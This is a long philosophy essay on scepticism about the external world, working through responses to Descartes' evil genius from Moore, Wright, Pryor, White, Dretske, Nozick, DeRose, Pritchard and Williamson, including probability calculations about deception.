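Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, points out that the argument needs a stronger assumption, because a necessary condition does not by itself produce a regress. Leite (2009), in *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, makes the same point with an example. He knows that he is on his university's graduate faculty and that he may serve on dissertation committees there. Since he knows that these go together, he could hardly know one without knowing the other, but he doesn't have to establish either first. In the same way,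 perhaps I know about the fire only if I know that I am not deceived, and know that I am not deceived only if I know about things like the fire. I could still know both. To get a regress, the sceptic must require me to know *first* that I am not deceived, on grounds independent of anything I have learned through my senses.

This is correct, but it gives little help to someone already looking for a test. People who know both things can go on knowing them, but Descartes has put both in doubt, so he cannot use either to recover the other.

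### Moore's hands

In 1939 Moore offered a proof of the external world. He held up his hands, said "Here is one hand, and here is another", and concluded that there are external objects. We can adapt his argument to the evil genius:

1. Here is a hand.
2. If here is a hand, I am not a handless victim of the evil genius.
3. So I am not a handless victim of the evil genius.

Moore thought that a proof needs only to be valid and to start from premises we know. He admitted that he could not prove he had a hand, but said we can know things we cannot prove. He was also more certain of his hand than of any premise the sceptic might use against it. Wright (2002), in *(Anti-)Sceptics Simple and Subtle*, finds much of this reasonable, but thinks the proof assumes what it sets out to prove. If I wonder whether the evil genius is showing me a hand that isn't there, looking at the hand will not reassure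 me.

To explain what has gone wrong, Wright asks when a reason to believe a premise is also a reason to believe the conclusion. Suppose Jones has eaten a large risotto of poisonous toadstools. We have reason to think he has absorbed a lethal dose, and therefore that he will soon die. Now suppose Jones has put a cross on a ballot paper. We have reason to think he has voted, and if he has voted, an election is taking place. But imagine a country that holds practice elections as often as real ones, as we hold fire drills. There the cross gives us no reason to think Jones has voted unless we have already found out that the election is real. So we cannot find out that it is real by reasoning from his vote.

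Wright says that in this case our warrant for the premise does not *transmit* to the conclusion. Closure still holds, because anyone with a warrant for believing that Jones has voted also has one for believing that an election is taking place, but they needed the second warrant in order to get the first.

According to Wright, a sceptic can say the same about Moore's hand, and then build a new argument on it:

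1. Only the evidence of my senses can justify my beliefs about particular material things.
2. That evidence has force only if I have an independent warrant for believing that there is a material world.
3. So I cannot get this warrant from my beliefs about particular things.
4. I cannot get it from anything else.
5. I need it, because the belief that there is a material world could be false.

If all this is right, everything I believe about material things depends on an assumption that I have no reason to accept. The ballot paper does not lead to scepticism about elections, because we can ask an official whether the election is real, but there is nobody outside the material world whom I can ask whether it is real.

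Moore's proof therefore cannot help a person who is already in doubt, since that person lacks what would make the premise credible. Moore himself may still know both that he has a hand and that he is not deceived, even if he could not have learned the second from the first. In the same way, a voter who knows that the election is real also knows that Jones has voted.

### Trusting experience without checking it first

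Pryor denies that the evidence of my senses needs an independent warrant. On his view, which he calls dogmatism, when I seem to see a fire I have some justification for believing that there is one, and I don't need a justification for believing anything else first. He argues that when my petrol gauge points to "E", my reason for thinking that the tank is empty depends on what I know about cars and gauges, whereas when I see a light ahead, I need no such background knowledge to be justified in believing that there is a light.

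I can lose this justification. Pryor imagines a ticker tape running across the bottom of my visual field with the words "You are a brain in a vat". I would then have to rule this out before I could trust what I saw. But without such evidence, I can be justified in believing that there is a fire, and can then deduce that I am not being deceived into seeing a fire where there is none.

Pryor defends dogmatism mainly by saying it is how we naturally think. If someone asks what justifies me in believing that there are hands in front of me, I say I can see them, and I do not add that I have checked my eyes. He thinks we should keep this view unless an objection forces us to give it up.

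He does not expect it to persuade a sceptic. He distinguishes an ambitious project, refuting the sceptic from premises the sceptic accepts, from a modest one, showing to our own satisfaction where the sceptic's argument fails. He thinks the ambitious project is unlikely to succeed and attempts only the modest one. He also distinguishes having a justification from being able to give one, just as a small child can have a good character without being able to defend it.

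This distinction matters when I ask the question for myself. Haddock argues in *A Dilemma for Dogmatism* that I cannot intelligibly take "It seems to me that there is a fire" as my justification for believing that there is one. Pryor can answer that my experience can justify my belief even if I do not cite it. But a person in doubt is looking for something to cite, and dogmatism does not provide it.

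### White's calculation

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that experience cannot justify me in the way Pryor describes, partly because of how probabilities work. Suppose that before I look at the fireplace, I give a probability of 0.01 to a fireless deception, in which the evil genius is about to show me a fire that does not exist. This hypothesis predicts with certainty that I will seem to see a fire. If it is false, the probability that I will seem to see one is only 0.1. I look, and I seem to see a fire. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the deception is now:

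(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.01 / 0.109 ≈ 0.09

So my experience has made the deception about nine times as probable as it was. The experience did not change the odds when we compared the bad case with a matching good case, but here I am comparing the deception with everything else that might have happened, including my seeing an empty grate. To find out how the experience changes the probability of a fire, I will suppose that if I am not deceived, I seem to see a fire exactly when there is one.

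| | Before I look | After I seem to see a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Fireless deception | 0.01 | 0.092 |
| No deception, and a fire | 0.099 | 0.908 |
| No deception, and no fire | 0.891 | 0 |

The fire and the deception have both become more probable, because my experience has ruled out the possibility in the last row. The dogmatist is therefore right that experience supports my belief in the fire. But my confidence that I am *not* in a fireless deception has fallen from 0.99 to about 0.91, so it is hard to see how deducing this from the fire could have given me a new reason to believe it. Wright (2012), in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement*, calls it undeniable that evidence can support an argument's premises while lowering the probability of its conclusion.

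White draws a further consequence. Let F be "There is a fire", D the fireless deception and e my experience. Then:

P(F | e) ≤ P(not D | e) ≤ P(not D)

The first inequality holds because a fire rules out a fireless deception, and the second because the experience is what I would expect if I were in one. Together they imply that looking cannot make me more confident that there is a fire than I was beforehand that I would not be in a fireless deception. That earlier confidence seems to be the prior assurance that dogmatists say I do not need.

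The result is worse for someone already in doubt. If I start with a probability of one half that I am deceived, seeming to see a fire raises it to about 0.91. This applies only to a deception that specifically includes a fire. If the genius showed me fires only as often as I would see them in the ordinary world, seeming to see one would not make the deception more probable.

Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* retells a story that White uses to make the result intuitive. While I am asleep, you will draw one of three cards at random and follow its instruction, which is to replace my hands with perfect fakes, to leave them alone, or to cut them off and leave the stumps. Before I look, the probability that I do not have fake hands is 2/3. I wake up and see what looks like a hand. This rules out the stumps and leaves the other two cards equally likely, so the probability falls to 1/2. The story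 is convincing, but a dogmatist can reply that my knowledge of the cards gives me a reason to distrust how my hands look, and that I ordinarily have no such reason.

#### How dogmatists reply

Nicholas Silins accepts the inequality but denies that it refutes dogmatism. Whenever I am justified in believing that there is a fire, I am also justified in believing that I exist, but my existence is not part of my reason for believing in the fire. Perhaps I must likewise have justification for thinking that I am not deceived, without relying on it. Moretti is not persuaded, because in White's calculation this justification limits how confident I can be of the fire, and the most natural explanation is that my justification for believing in the fire depends on it. Weatherson and others would instead revise the standard rules of probability to fit dogmatism.

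Moretti himself replies that White's calculation wrongly starts from my *belief* that it seems to me there is a fire. The dogmatist says that the experience itself justifies me in believing there is a fire, and the experience presents a fire to me, not a seeming. Since a fire is incompatible with a deception in which there is no fire, the experience can count against the deception even if my belief about the experience counts in favour of it.

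Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, puts a similar idea in mathematical form. He lets the experience directly raise the probability of "There is a fire", then adjusts the other probabilities to fit. If that probability rises to 0.95 in our example, and I adjust for nothing else, the probability of the deception falls from 0.01 to about 0.0006.

These replies show that dogmatism is consistent with probability theory, but they work best for someone who is not thinking about appearances. Suppose I also notice that there seems to me to be a fire, as I would if I were wondering whether things are as they seem. I can then rule out the case in which there is no deception and no fire, so the remaining 0.05 must all go to the deception, which is now more probable than when I started. It becomes less probable only if the experience makes me over 99 per cent confident of the fire, and nothing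 in the calculation requires that. Moretti himself agrees that my confidence that I am not deceived should fall if I have the experience and also believe that I am having it.

### The better explanation

How much White's result should worry me depends on how probable I think deception is before I look. If I have good reason to think it very improbable, it will still be improbable afterwards. Vogel finds replies like Moore's unsatisfactory and thinks scepticism needs a substantive solution. As a solution, he has argued that the ordinary world explains my experiences better than a deceiver does.

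I see flames, feel warmth when I hold out my hand, and later find ashes where the flames were. A burning log explains all of this, and why I feel less warmth as I walk away. In the simplest story about the evil genius, I have each of these experiences just because it wanted me to. That would have explained flames that felt icy just as well. A detective who explains every clue by saying that somebody planted it has the same problem, because he could have said this whatever the clues had been.

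The sceptic can improve the story by having the genius copy the structure of the ordinary world in its mind, as Chalmers's demon does. The story then seems as good an explanation as the ordinary one, since every log and hand has a counterpart in the genius's mind.

The copy needs more laws than the ordinary world. In the ordinary world, two logs cannot be in the same place at once because of what it is for solid things to take up space. In the copy, a log's "place" might be a set of stored numbers, and nothing about numbers prevents two logs from having the same ones, so the genius has to add a rule against it. Similarly, a ball rolls smoothly because it is round. Its counterpart in the copy is not round, so it needs some other property and a law connecting that property with the appearance of rolling. We normally prefer an explanation that accounts for the same experiences with fewer laws.

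A sceptic may object that the genius needs only one aim, which is to make everything appear as it would in an ordinary world. But to predict anything from this aim, I have to work out how an ordinary world would behave and then add a genius who imitates it. A harder objection to answer is that the genius's world contains fewer *things*, perhaps only two minds, and there is no agreed way to weigh fewer things against more laws. Making the copy perfect doesn't help the sceptic, because if the genius's ideas had everything that matters about places and shapes, Chalmers would say that there really was a fire in front of me.

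Unlike Moore's proof, this argument starts from how things appear, so it can be addressed to a person in doubt. But that person must still trust their memory, because the orderly pattern extends over time, and Descartes supposes in the Second Meditation that his memories are false. They must also accept that a simpler explanation is more likely to be true, and our evidence that simple explanations serve us well comes from investigating the world that is now in question. Pryor mentions the related view that orderly experiences are unlikely to come from a demon, but does not find it fully convincing.

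Someone who grants these assumptions has a reason to believe in the fire rather than the deception, and the argument from underdetermination was that I had no such reason. It is less clear whether this is enough for knowledge, as it was with the lottery ticket. Moretti suggests that if we can set our starting probabilities by virtues such as simplicity, dogmatism probably has no force of its own against the sceptic.

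### "There are no evil demons"

Leite thinks we do not need a theory of explanation or perception to reply to the sceptic. He starts from everything an ordinary person believes, including that there are no evil demons. When the sceptic says that I do not know I am not deceived, Leite thinks I should reject the premise as plainly false, as I would if someone argued that we are not in the twenty-first century because the year is not after 1999.

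One might object that I cannot use "There are no evil demons" as evidence, since I would believe it even if a demon were deceiving me. Leite replies that if a demon were deceiving me, I would only think I had this evidence. He compares this to the case of a man who slurs his words when drunk but is always convinced he is speaking clearly. When sober, the man can still have evidence that he is not slurring, although he would think he had the same evidence if he were drunk.

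A stronger objection is that a demon would make me unreliable about whether there are demons, so I need independent grounds for thinking that there are none. Leite answers with the absurd hypothesis that anyone with a brunet parent is hopeless at weighing evidence and has badly distorted senses, and that the brain hides this by filling in the gaps. If this were true, such people would be unreliable about everything they might use to refute it. Leite has a brunet parent but thinks he may still dismiss the hypothesis, because nothing supports it. So our ordinary practice does not seem to require independent grounds.

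Leite does not simply repeat Moore's proof. He agrees that it would be bad reasoning to start with no opinion about whether George W. Bush is a woman carrying out a massive deception, observe that Bush looks like a man, and infer that there is no deception. In *Immediate Warrant, Epistemic Responsibility, and Moorean Dogmatism*, Leite (2008) likewise accepts that experience can justify a belief directly but rules out Moore's way of reasoning from it. He thinks giving a reason to dismiss a suggestion is different from inferring that it is false. For example, when an acquaintance told a gay friend of Leite's that she was straight, the friend replied that she had been dating the same woman for five years, which was a reason to dismiss the suggestion rather than an explanation of how she had found out that she was gay.

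This is a good reply to a sceptic who claims only to be drawing out what we already believe, because a bare possibility does not ordinarily oblige anyone to give up a belief. It is less clear why we may dismiss the demon. A lack of evidence for a deception usually counts against it because most deceptions leave traces. If Bush were a woman, a doctor or a relative would probably have said so by now. A perfect deceiver would leave no traces, so their absence is much weaker evidence against one. The brunet example suggests that we dismiss such hypotheses anyway, but it doesn't explain why we are right to.

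Leite accepts that a reply can be correct without convincing an opponent. If I have merely read about the evil genius and still believe that there are no demons, he gives me a reason not to stop believing it. He could also tell Descartes that there was no everyday reason to set this belief aside, but Descartes did so because he was looking for perfect knowledge. Leite does not try to meet that standard, since he assumes that ordinary knowledge is fallible.

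## Whether I need to know that I am not deceived

Suppose all these replies fail, and Descartes, awake beside a real fire, does not know that the evil genius is not deceiving him. The sceptic concludes that he does not know there is a fire either. Some philosophers grant his ignorance about the evil genius but say he still knows there is a fire. Others say that what he can truly claim to know depends on what people are discussing.

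### Zebras and painted mules

Fred Dretske's *Epistemic Operators* (1970) gives the best-known example of knowing one thing without knowing another that obviously follows from it. You take your son to the zoo and tell him that the striped animals are zebras. You know what zebras look like, and the sign on the pen says "Zebras", so most people would say that you know. If they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo authorities have cleverly disguised. But you have not examined their coats or asked a keeper, and your evidence that they are zebras doesn't rule this out, because disguised mules would look the same. Dretske thinks that you do not know that they are not disguised mules, however unlikely the trick is, but that you still know they are zebras, in which case closure has exceptions.

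To make this less surprising, Dretske compares knowing with explaining. Suppose Brenda was full, so she did not order dessert. Her being full explains why she did not order a dessert and eat it, but not why she did not order one and throw it at the waiter, although she could not have thrown a dessert without ordering it. When we explain something, we have a limited range of alternatives in mind. Dretske thinks that to know something, we likewise have to rule out only the *relevant alternatives*, which are roughly the things that might have happened instead in the circumstances. If there had been no fire in Descartes' room, the grate would have been cold or full of ash, and he can tell a fire from those. He does not have to rule out an evil genius deceiving him, because that is not what would have happened instead.

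*The Case against Closure* (Dretske, 2014) adds that we could not learn from any source of information that we are not deceived. You may learn from a meter whose pointer stands at 5 that a quantity is 5, but however closely you look at the pointer, you do not also learn that the quantity is not really 2 and the meter faulty. Similarly, you can remember having granola for breakfast, but you do not remember that the past is real. Dretske concludes that we must either deny closure or accept scepticism. Vogel would reject this choice because he argues that the ordinary world is the better explanation. But if Dretske is right that nothing could give us this knowledge, it is fortunate that we can know ordinary things without it.

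### Tracking the fire

Dretske admits that his definition of a relevant alternative is not very precise. The American philosopher Robert Nozick offered a more exact account of knowledge in 1981, which also appears in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988). He says that you know *p* when:

1. *p* is true.
2. You believe *p*.
3. If *p* were false, you would not believe it. (Sensitivity)
4. If *p* were true, you would believe it. (Adherence)

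Sensitivity concerns only what would have happened if *p* had been false, so a belief can be sensitive even if you could possibly be wrong. Similarly, "If I had missed the train, I would have been late" can be true even though a passing helicopter could conceivably have picked me up. Adherence is needed for cases in which a sensitive belief is not knowledge. Suppose the evil genius gives Descartes the true belief that an evil genius is deceiving him. His belief is sensitive, because he would not hold it if he were not deceived. But the genius could just as easily have given him the opposite belief, so his belief fails adherence and he does not know that he is deceived.

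Now suppose that Descartes is awake by the fire:

1. He truly believes that there is a fire. If there had been no fire, nobody would have lit one, and he would have seen a cold grate and not believed in a fire. If things had been slightly different but the fire had still been burning, he would still have believed in it. So he knows that there is a fire.
2. He truly believes that he is not in a fireless deception. But if he were in one, he would still believe that he was not. So he does not know that he is not in a fireless deception.
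3. He knows that if there is a fire, he is not in a fireless deception.
4. So he can know something, and know what it entails, without knowing what it entails. Closure fails.

This happens because each belief has to pass a different test. We test his belief in the fire by imagining a cold grate, but we have to imagine an evil genius to test his belief that he is not deceived.

Nozick accuses the sceptic of inconsistency. The sceptic says I do not know that I am not deceived because I would believe it even if I were deceived, which assumes that knowledge must be sensitive. The sceptic then uses closure to conclude that I do not know there is a fire, but closure fails if knowledge must be sensitive. This is a good objection to a sceptic who argues this way. Another sceptic could say that I do not know I am not deceived because my evidence doesn't favour it, without appealing to sensitivity.

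The British philosopher Edward Craig objected that Nozick's account helps only if deception is a remote possibility. If we may assume that it is, Craig says, we don't need a reply to the sceptic, and if we may not, Nozick has not given us one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Skepticism* answers that the sceptic claimed knowledge was impossible, and that Nozick has shown how it is possible. Nozick set out only to explain to people who already think they know things how they could know them, without having to convince the sceptic.

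Nozick can therefore say that Descartes, if he is not deceived, knows there is a fire. But Descartes himself can say only, "If the world is roughly as I think it is, I know that there is a fire," because by Nozick's own account he does not know that he is not being deceived about the world.

### The price of denying closure

If Nozick is right, Descartes could truly say, "I know that there is a fire, but I do not know that I am not in a fireless deception." The American philosopher Keith DeRose calls such sentences "abominable conjunctions". His example is someone who knows that they have hands but not that they are not a handless brain in a vat. Dretske agrees that these sentences sound ridiculous but thinks they could be true. "The refrigerator is empty, but has lots of things in it" sounds ridiculous too, but only because we do not normally count gas as something in a refrigerator. It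 can still be true, since an empty refrigerator contains plenty of gas molecules.

John Hawthorne, who debates closure with Dretske in the same book, replies that the oddity extends to what we believe as well as what we say. If I think that Descartes knows there is a fire and has deduced that he is not in a deception where there is no fire, I also believe that he knows he is not in one. The conventions of conversation might explain why I don't say something I believe, but not why I believe the opposite.

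Hawthorne also argues that denying closure commits Dretske to denying something even more obvious. Applied to the fire, his argument is:

1. Descartes knows that there is a fire.
2. "There is a fire" is plainly equivalent to "There is a fire, and I am not in a fireless deception", so he can come to know this longer claim.
3. Anyone who knows that two things are both true can come to know each of them by deduction.
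4. So Descartes can come to know that he is not in a fireless deception.

Dretske cannot easily reject the second line, because the two claims are true in exactly the same situations. So he seems to have to reject the third. The sensitivity condition gives the same result. If the longer claim had been false, the grate would have been cold, and Descartes would not have believed the claim. His belief in the whole claim is therefore sensitive, although his belief in its second half is not. Rejecting the third line is a more serious problem for Dretske than an odd sentence, because he himself wrote in 1970 that it was "fairly obvious" that anyone who knows P and Q knows Q.

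According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* (2001), one of the main arguments against closure is that closure fails on the correct analysis of knowledge. Nozick's argument is of this kind, so it succeeds only if his analysis is correct. In *Nozick on Knowledge*, Saul Kripke describes a driver looking at a real red barn in a countryside full of fake barns, none of which is red. If it were not a red barn, the driver would not believe that it was one. But if it were not a barn at all, it might be a fake of some other colour, and he would still think it was a barn. Nozick therefore has to say that the driver knows there is a red barn in front of him but not that there is a barn. This is hard to accept even for someone who denies closure, since the example does not involve an evil genius.

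Dretske tries to avoid this result by asking whether the driver would have had the same *reasons*, not the same belief. If he thinks it is a barn because it looks like a red barn, he has a reason he would not have had unless it was a barn. Baumann says that almost all objections of this kind to Nozick have met with interesting replies, but in 2020 Barrington published thirteen new counterexamples.

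One of Hawthorne's examples bears more directly on the evil genius. On Monday I have good reasons to believe that I will meet you on Wednesday, and on Wednesday we meet. In many cases like this, we would say that I knew on Monday that we would meet. But if you had failed to turn up, I would still have had the same reasons and the same belief on Monday. If I can know this even though my belief is not sensitive, then Descartes may also know that he is not deceived, and we need not deny closure.

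### Upstairs and downstairs

One can accept the idea of relevant alternatives without denying closure. Stine (1976) agrees that someone can know an animal is a zebra without any particular evidence that it is not a painted mule, but she keeps closure by adopting a form of *contextualism*. This is the view that the standard someone must meet for us to say truly that they "know" something depends on our conversation. Many other words work like this. For example, a six-foot man is "tall" in most conversations but not when a basketball coach is choosing a team.

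DeRose gave an influential account of how the standard for knowledge changes. He measures the strength of someone's position by how different things could have been with their beliefs still matching the facts. Descartes is in a stronger position if he is looking at the fire now than if he last looked an hour ago, because he would now notice if it went out, rather than wrongly believing it was still burning. When we say that someone knows something, or doesn't, DeRose holds that the standard tends to rise until their belief in it would have to be sensitive to count as knowledge.

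Suppose that two of Descartes' friends are talking downstairs, and one says, "Descartes knows that there is a fire in his room." To meet their standard, he has to be right about the fire in situations such as one in which nobody lit it, and he would be. None of these situations includes an evil genius, so he is also right in all of them that he is not deceived. By his friends' standard, he therefore knows both that there is a fire and that he is not deceived. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he needs only a stubborn belief to know that he is not deceived.

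Upstairs, someone says, "Descartes does not know that he is not deceived." This raises the standard to include situations in which an evil genius makes him wrong about almost everything. By this standard he knows neither that he is not deceived nor that there is a fire. People cannot truly say, within a single conversation, that he knows there is a fire but does not know that he is not in a fireless deception, so closure holds in each conversation.

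David Lewis defended another version in *Elusive knowledge* (1996). As Piazza and Dolcini (2020) explain in *Possibilities Regained*, he held that we can truly say that someone knows something if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those we are properly ignoring. Once someone mentions the evil genius, we are no longer ignoring it. According to *Compartmentalized Knowledge*, knowledge on this view evaporates when we attend to possibilities of error. Stewart Cohen also holds that the evidence a person needs varies with the conversation. *S knows that p* (2014) argues that Cohen and Lewis must therefore accept that, in some conversations, people can know things that their evidence underdetermines. So they can reply to the argument from underdetermination as well as the one from closure.

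Dretske complains that contextualism makes philosophers who worry about deception "the most ignorant people in the world". Hawthorne replies that Dretske has misunderstood contextualism. The standard for knowledge depends on who is *saying* that someone knows, not on what that person is thinking. Descartes' friends downstairs can therefore truly say that he knows there is a fire while he sits upstairs worrying about the evil genius. Descartes cannot truly say this himself, and at most can say that, if he is awake, his friends are right to say that he "knows".

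This is not much comfort to Descartes. *Ignorance and knowledge* calls contextualism a capitulation, because it lets the sceptic win whenever anyone discusses scepticism. A contextualist can answer that the sceptic wins only in the way a pedant does by insisting that a refrigerator is not empty because there is air in it. But sceptics may be arguing that Descartes does not know there is a fire even by the ordinary standard we use when we say that a juror knows the suspect was in Cleveland. Contextualists say that he does know by that standard, but they cannot defend this just by pointing out that there are other standards.

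We also react differently in the two cases. If I say the refrigerator is empty and someone mentions the air in it, I reply that I meant food, and I do not take back what I said. But someone whom the sceptic has persuaded says, "I thought I knew there was a fire, but I didn't." If only the standard had changed, there would be nothing to take back. Contextualists can reply that we do not notice the change, but they then have to explain why we notice it so easily with "empty" and not with "know".

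### What we take for granted

When Descartes holds out his hand to test whether the fire is still hot, he doesn't also test whether he has a hand. Wittgenstein, in the notes published after his death as *On Certainty*, compared assumptions like this one to hinges, which have to stay in place for a door to turn. He remarked that if he doubted whether he had two hands, he did not see why he should trust his eyes when he looked for them. He therefore thought Moore was mistaken to say that he *knew* he had hands, as if he had found this out. Readers of these unfinished notes disagree about whether Wittgenstein thought we know such things in some other way.

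The British philosopher Duncan Pritchard has developed this idea into a reply to the argument from closure. Closure covers beliefs that we reach by deduction, and Pritchard argues that I cannot reach the belief that I am not radically deceived in this way. On his view, I was committed to it before I reasoned about anything, and I neither hold it nor give it up for reasons. So he thinks it is not the kind of belief that could be knowledge, and closure doesn't apply to it. He can then say that the undeceived Descartes knows there is a fire without knowing that he is undeceived, and that this is no failure on Descartes' part because nobody could know such a thing.

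Our commitment to not being deceived may not be so different from other beliefs. Descartes seems to suspend it in the First Meditation because of an argument, and to resume it because he thinks he has proved that God is no deceiver. Pritchard could answer that Descartes never really suspended it, since he did not seriously doubt that the world exists. But Descartes would still have to say that he knows there is a fire and does not know that he is not deceived. Pritchard explains why this claim does not violate closure, but it sounds no better than it did when Dretske accepted it.

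Wright had suggested that we have some warrants we never earned, and in 2004 he developed this into a theory of *entitlement*. Roughly, I am entitled to trust something I take for granted in an inquiry if I have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further assumptions that were no more secure. When Descartes looks to see if the fire is lit, he takes it for granted that his eyes are working. He could test them only by trusting something else. Wright would therefore say that Descartes may trust his eyes without evidence and that, if he seems to see a fire, he has a warrant for believing there is one.

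Wright argues partly from what we stand to gain by trusting our senses. If Descartes trusts his senses and they are reliable, he will learn a great deal. If they are not reliable, he would not have learned anything about the world by distrusting them either. Pritchard and Carrie Jenkins object that this resembles the wager of the French philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that we should believe in God because we have so much to gain if he exists. Even if Pascal is right about what we should do, he has given us no reason to think that God exists. Trusting his senses may also leave a deceived Descartes worse off, because he will believe all kinds of falsehoods about the earth and the sky that he would have avoided by suspending judgement.

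Wright (2008), in *Internal—External*, begins a reply to the comparison with Pascal by distinguishing norms that help us believe what is true from norms we must generally follow to have beliefs at all. You can play chess without trying to win, perhaps to encourage a learner, but you are not playing chess if you ignore the rules. Similarly, Wright thinks, someone who made no effort to fit their beliefs to the evidence, or to one another, would not really have beliefs. So if we are justified in trusting something without evidence, our justification need not be only that trusting it benefits us.

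This does show a difference from Pascal's wager. Someone can decline the wager and still form beliefs about everything else, whereas someone who trusted none of their faculties could hardly form any. But people who follow every rule for having beliefs can still have false ones. The deceived Descartes has no more reason than the waking one to doubt his eyes, and he is no better able to test them without trusting something else. He is therefore equally entitled to trust them, even though there is no fire. The waking Descartes can say, "I am entitled to rely on my eyes, and I seem to see a fire, so I have a warrant for believing that there is one." But he cannot use the entitlement as evidence that he is awake, because he would have it even if he were deceived.

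## Whether the good case differs, and whether that helps the person asking

The waking Descartes and the deceived one may be equally entitled to trust their eyes, but only the waking one is looking at a fire. Some philosophers think this gives him better evidence, not just better luck. If they are right, we can't infer anything about what the waking Descartes knows from the deceived one's ignorance. Stroud objects that this doesn't help someone who wants to find out which case he is in.

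### What the victim cannot tell

Williamson defends a reply of this kind in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He accepts that the victim is badly placed, and McGlynn's *'This is the Bad Case'* (2018) quotes Williamson's remark that in the bad case "one cannot know just how bad one's case is". If the genius is deceiving Descartes, Descartes does not know that he is not awake beside a real fire. Even if he believes that something is deceiving him, he does not know it.

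Williamson points out that even if a victim of the evil genius cannot tell that he is a victim, it does not follow that the waking Descartes cannot tell that he is not one. Similarly, you can tell that you are conscious even though an unconscious person cannot tell that he is unconscious.

More exactly, a case is possible for all someone knows if everything they know would be true in it. The deceived Descartes knows that he exists and that there seems to be a fire. Both would be true in the good case, so for all he knows he is in the good case. The waking Descartes also knows that there is a fire. This would be false in a deception in which there is no fire, so what he knows rules out such a deception.

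This would be circular as a proof that the waking Descartes knows about the fire, because it assumes that he does. It shows only that his knowledge is consistent with the victim's ignorance. The sceptic can reply that an unconscious person has no experiences, whereas the deceived Descartes has all the evidence that the waking one has. The claim about evidence needs a separate argument.

Ofra Magidor even denies that victims must be ignorant of their predicament. She imagines a brain in a vat called Jill who, when she seems to see her hands, believes that she has *virtual* hands and infers that a computer is simulating her world. This way of forming beliefs is extremely reliable in a vat, so Magidor thinks a reliabilist has no reason to deny that Jill knows these things. McGlynn replies that Jill seems closer to being irrational than to knowing anything, because nothing explains why she believes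 in virtual hands and not ordinary ones. He also sees no more reason to think she could rule out a demon than to think she could tell a vat from a bottle. The example is awkward for anyone who thinks that knowledge requires only reliability, but it does not show how a victim could find out the truth.

### The argument for equal evidence

Why think that Descartes has the same evidence in both cases? Cheng (2008), in *Evaluating Williamson's Anti-Scepticism*, quotes the argument that Williamson offers on the sceptic's behalf:

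1. Suppose that Descartes' evidence in the bad case differs from his evidence in the good case.
2. Then in the bad case he can deduce that he is not in the good case, because his evidence is not what it would be there.
3. But in the bad case he cannot know that he is not in the good case.
4. So his evidence is the same in both cases.

The second line assumes that Descartes, in the bad case, knows what his evidence is. But people can be wrong about what their evidence is. A juror who misheard "Thursday" as "Tuesday" thinks she has testimony about Tuesday, but she has none. Similarly, if the waking Descartes' evidence includes the fact that there is a fire, the deceived Descartes will wrongly think that his own evidence includes it. He does not know that their evidence differs, so he cannot deduce anything from the difference.

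A sceptic may say that the juror is a poor comparison, since the testimony was outside her mind. On this view our evidence, strictly speaking, is how things appear to us, and we cannot be wrong about that. Williamson argues that we are not always in a position to know even how things appear to us.

### A fire that burns down

Suppose Descartes watches his fire burn down over an hour, until the bright room is dark. He has no clock and is not counting. The light fades so slowly that he can never tell how the room looks at one second from how it looks at the next. Number the seconds from 0 to 3,600, and suppose that his evidence is just how things appear to him and that he always knows what it is. The sceptic's reasoning then applies to every pair of neighbouring seconds:

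1. At second *i*, Descartes cannot know that he is not at second *i* + 1.
2. If his evidence at the two seconds differed, he could deduce at second *i* that he was not at second *i* + 1.
3. So his evidence at the two seconds is the same.

Write E*ᵢ* for his evidence at second *i*. Then:

E₀ = E₁ = E₂ = … = E₃₆₀₀

So his evidence in the bright room is the same as his evidence in the dark, which is absurd. Williamson concludes that we should give up the assumption that Descartes always knows what his evidence is. In *Knowledge First*, he uses a similar series of cases to argue against the principle that a person's beliefs are equally justified in any two cases the person cannot tell apart.

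The argument's first premise depends on the limits of Descartes' eyesight, and it would still be true however precisely we described the look of the room. So although the argument resembles the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, it doesn't depend on a vague word as that puzzle does.

The sceptic has a better reply, which is that people have the same evidence whenever things appear *exactly* the same to them. The series does not refute this, because the look of the room changes slightly from one second to the next, whereas things look exactly the same in the good case and the bad case. But it was attractive to say that evidence consists of appearances because we seemed unable to be wrong about them. If, on any view, we can be ignorant of what our evidence is, this is no longer a reason to leave the fire out of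 our evidence. Williamson has removed the main support for the claim that the evidence is the same in both cases, though he has not shown that the claim is false.

His view raises a problem, which Williamson (2000) puts as a question in *Scepticism and evidence*. Rational people respect their evidence, but how can they respect it unless they know what it is? Perhaps we must do so the way a driver with an imperfect speedometer obeys a speed limit, by trying and sometimes failing without noticing. The deceived Descartes would then be more confident that there is a fire than his evidence allows, which is hard to reconcile with the common judgement that he is perfectly reasonable.

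### Evidence as knowledge

Williamson proposes that a person's evidence is everything the person knows. The waking Descartes knows that there is a fire, so this is part of his evidence. It cannot be part of the deceived Descartes' evidence, because in his case there is no fire.

This changes the result of White's calculation, in which seeming to see a fire raised the probability of a fireless deception to about 0.09. If the waking Descartes' evidence includes the fire itself, that probability is zero on his evidence. It is still about 0.09 for the deceived Descartes, whose evidence is only that there seems to be a fire, though both may think it is zero.

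Cheng accuses Williamson of begging the question. He says Williamson borrows from science a notion of evidence that counts only public, true propositions, whereas sceptics who speak of "the same evidence" mean that the person could find no difference in experience. Pointing out that scientists use the word differently does not answer the sceptics.

This complaint would be fair if Williamson were trying to convince a doubter that there is a fire, but he is examining an argument that the waking Descartes does not know there is one. Nobody disputes that the waking and dreaming experiences are indistinguishable, but the argument also needs the claim that Descartes has no better evidence awake than dreaming. Cheng says that sceptics infer this claim from indistinguishability rather than merely assuming it, but the example of the fire burning down casts doubt on that inference.

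Cheng also suggests that sceptics need only equal support, not equal evidence. Two arguments can be equally valid with different premises, and the two Descartes might likewise have different evidence that supports their beliefs equally well. Cheng thinks the sceptic wins if the two are "equally justified, but only the former has knowledge", where the former is the person in the good case. But the sceptic denied that this person has knowledge, so the sceptic would be wrong in that case.

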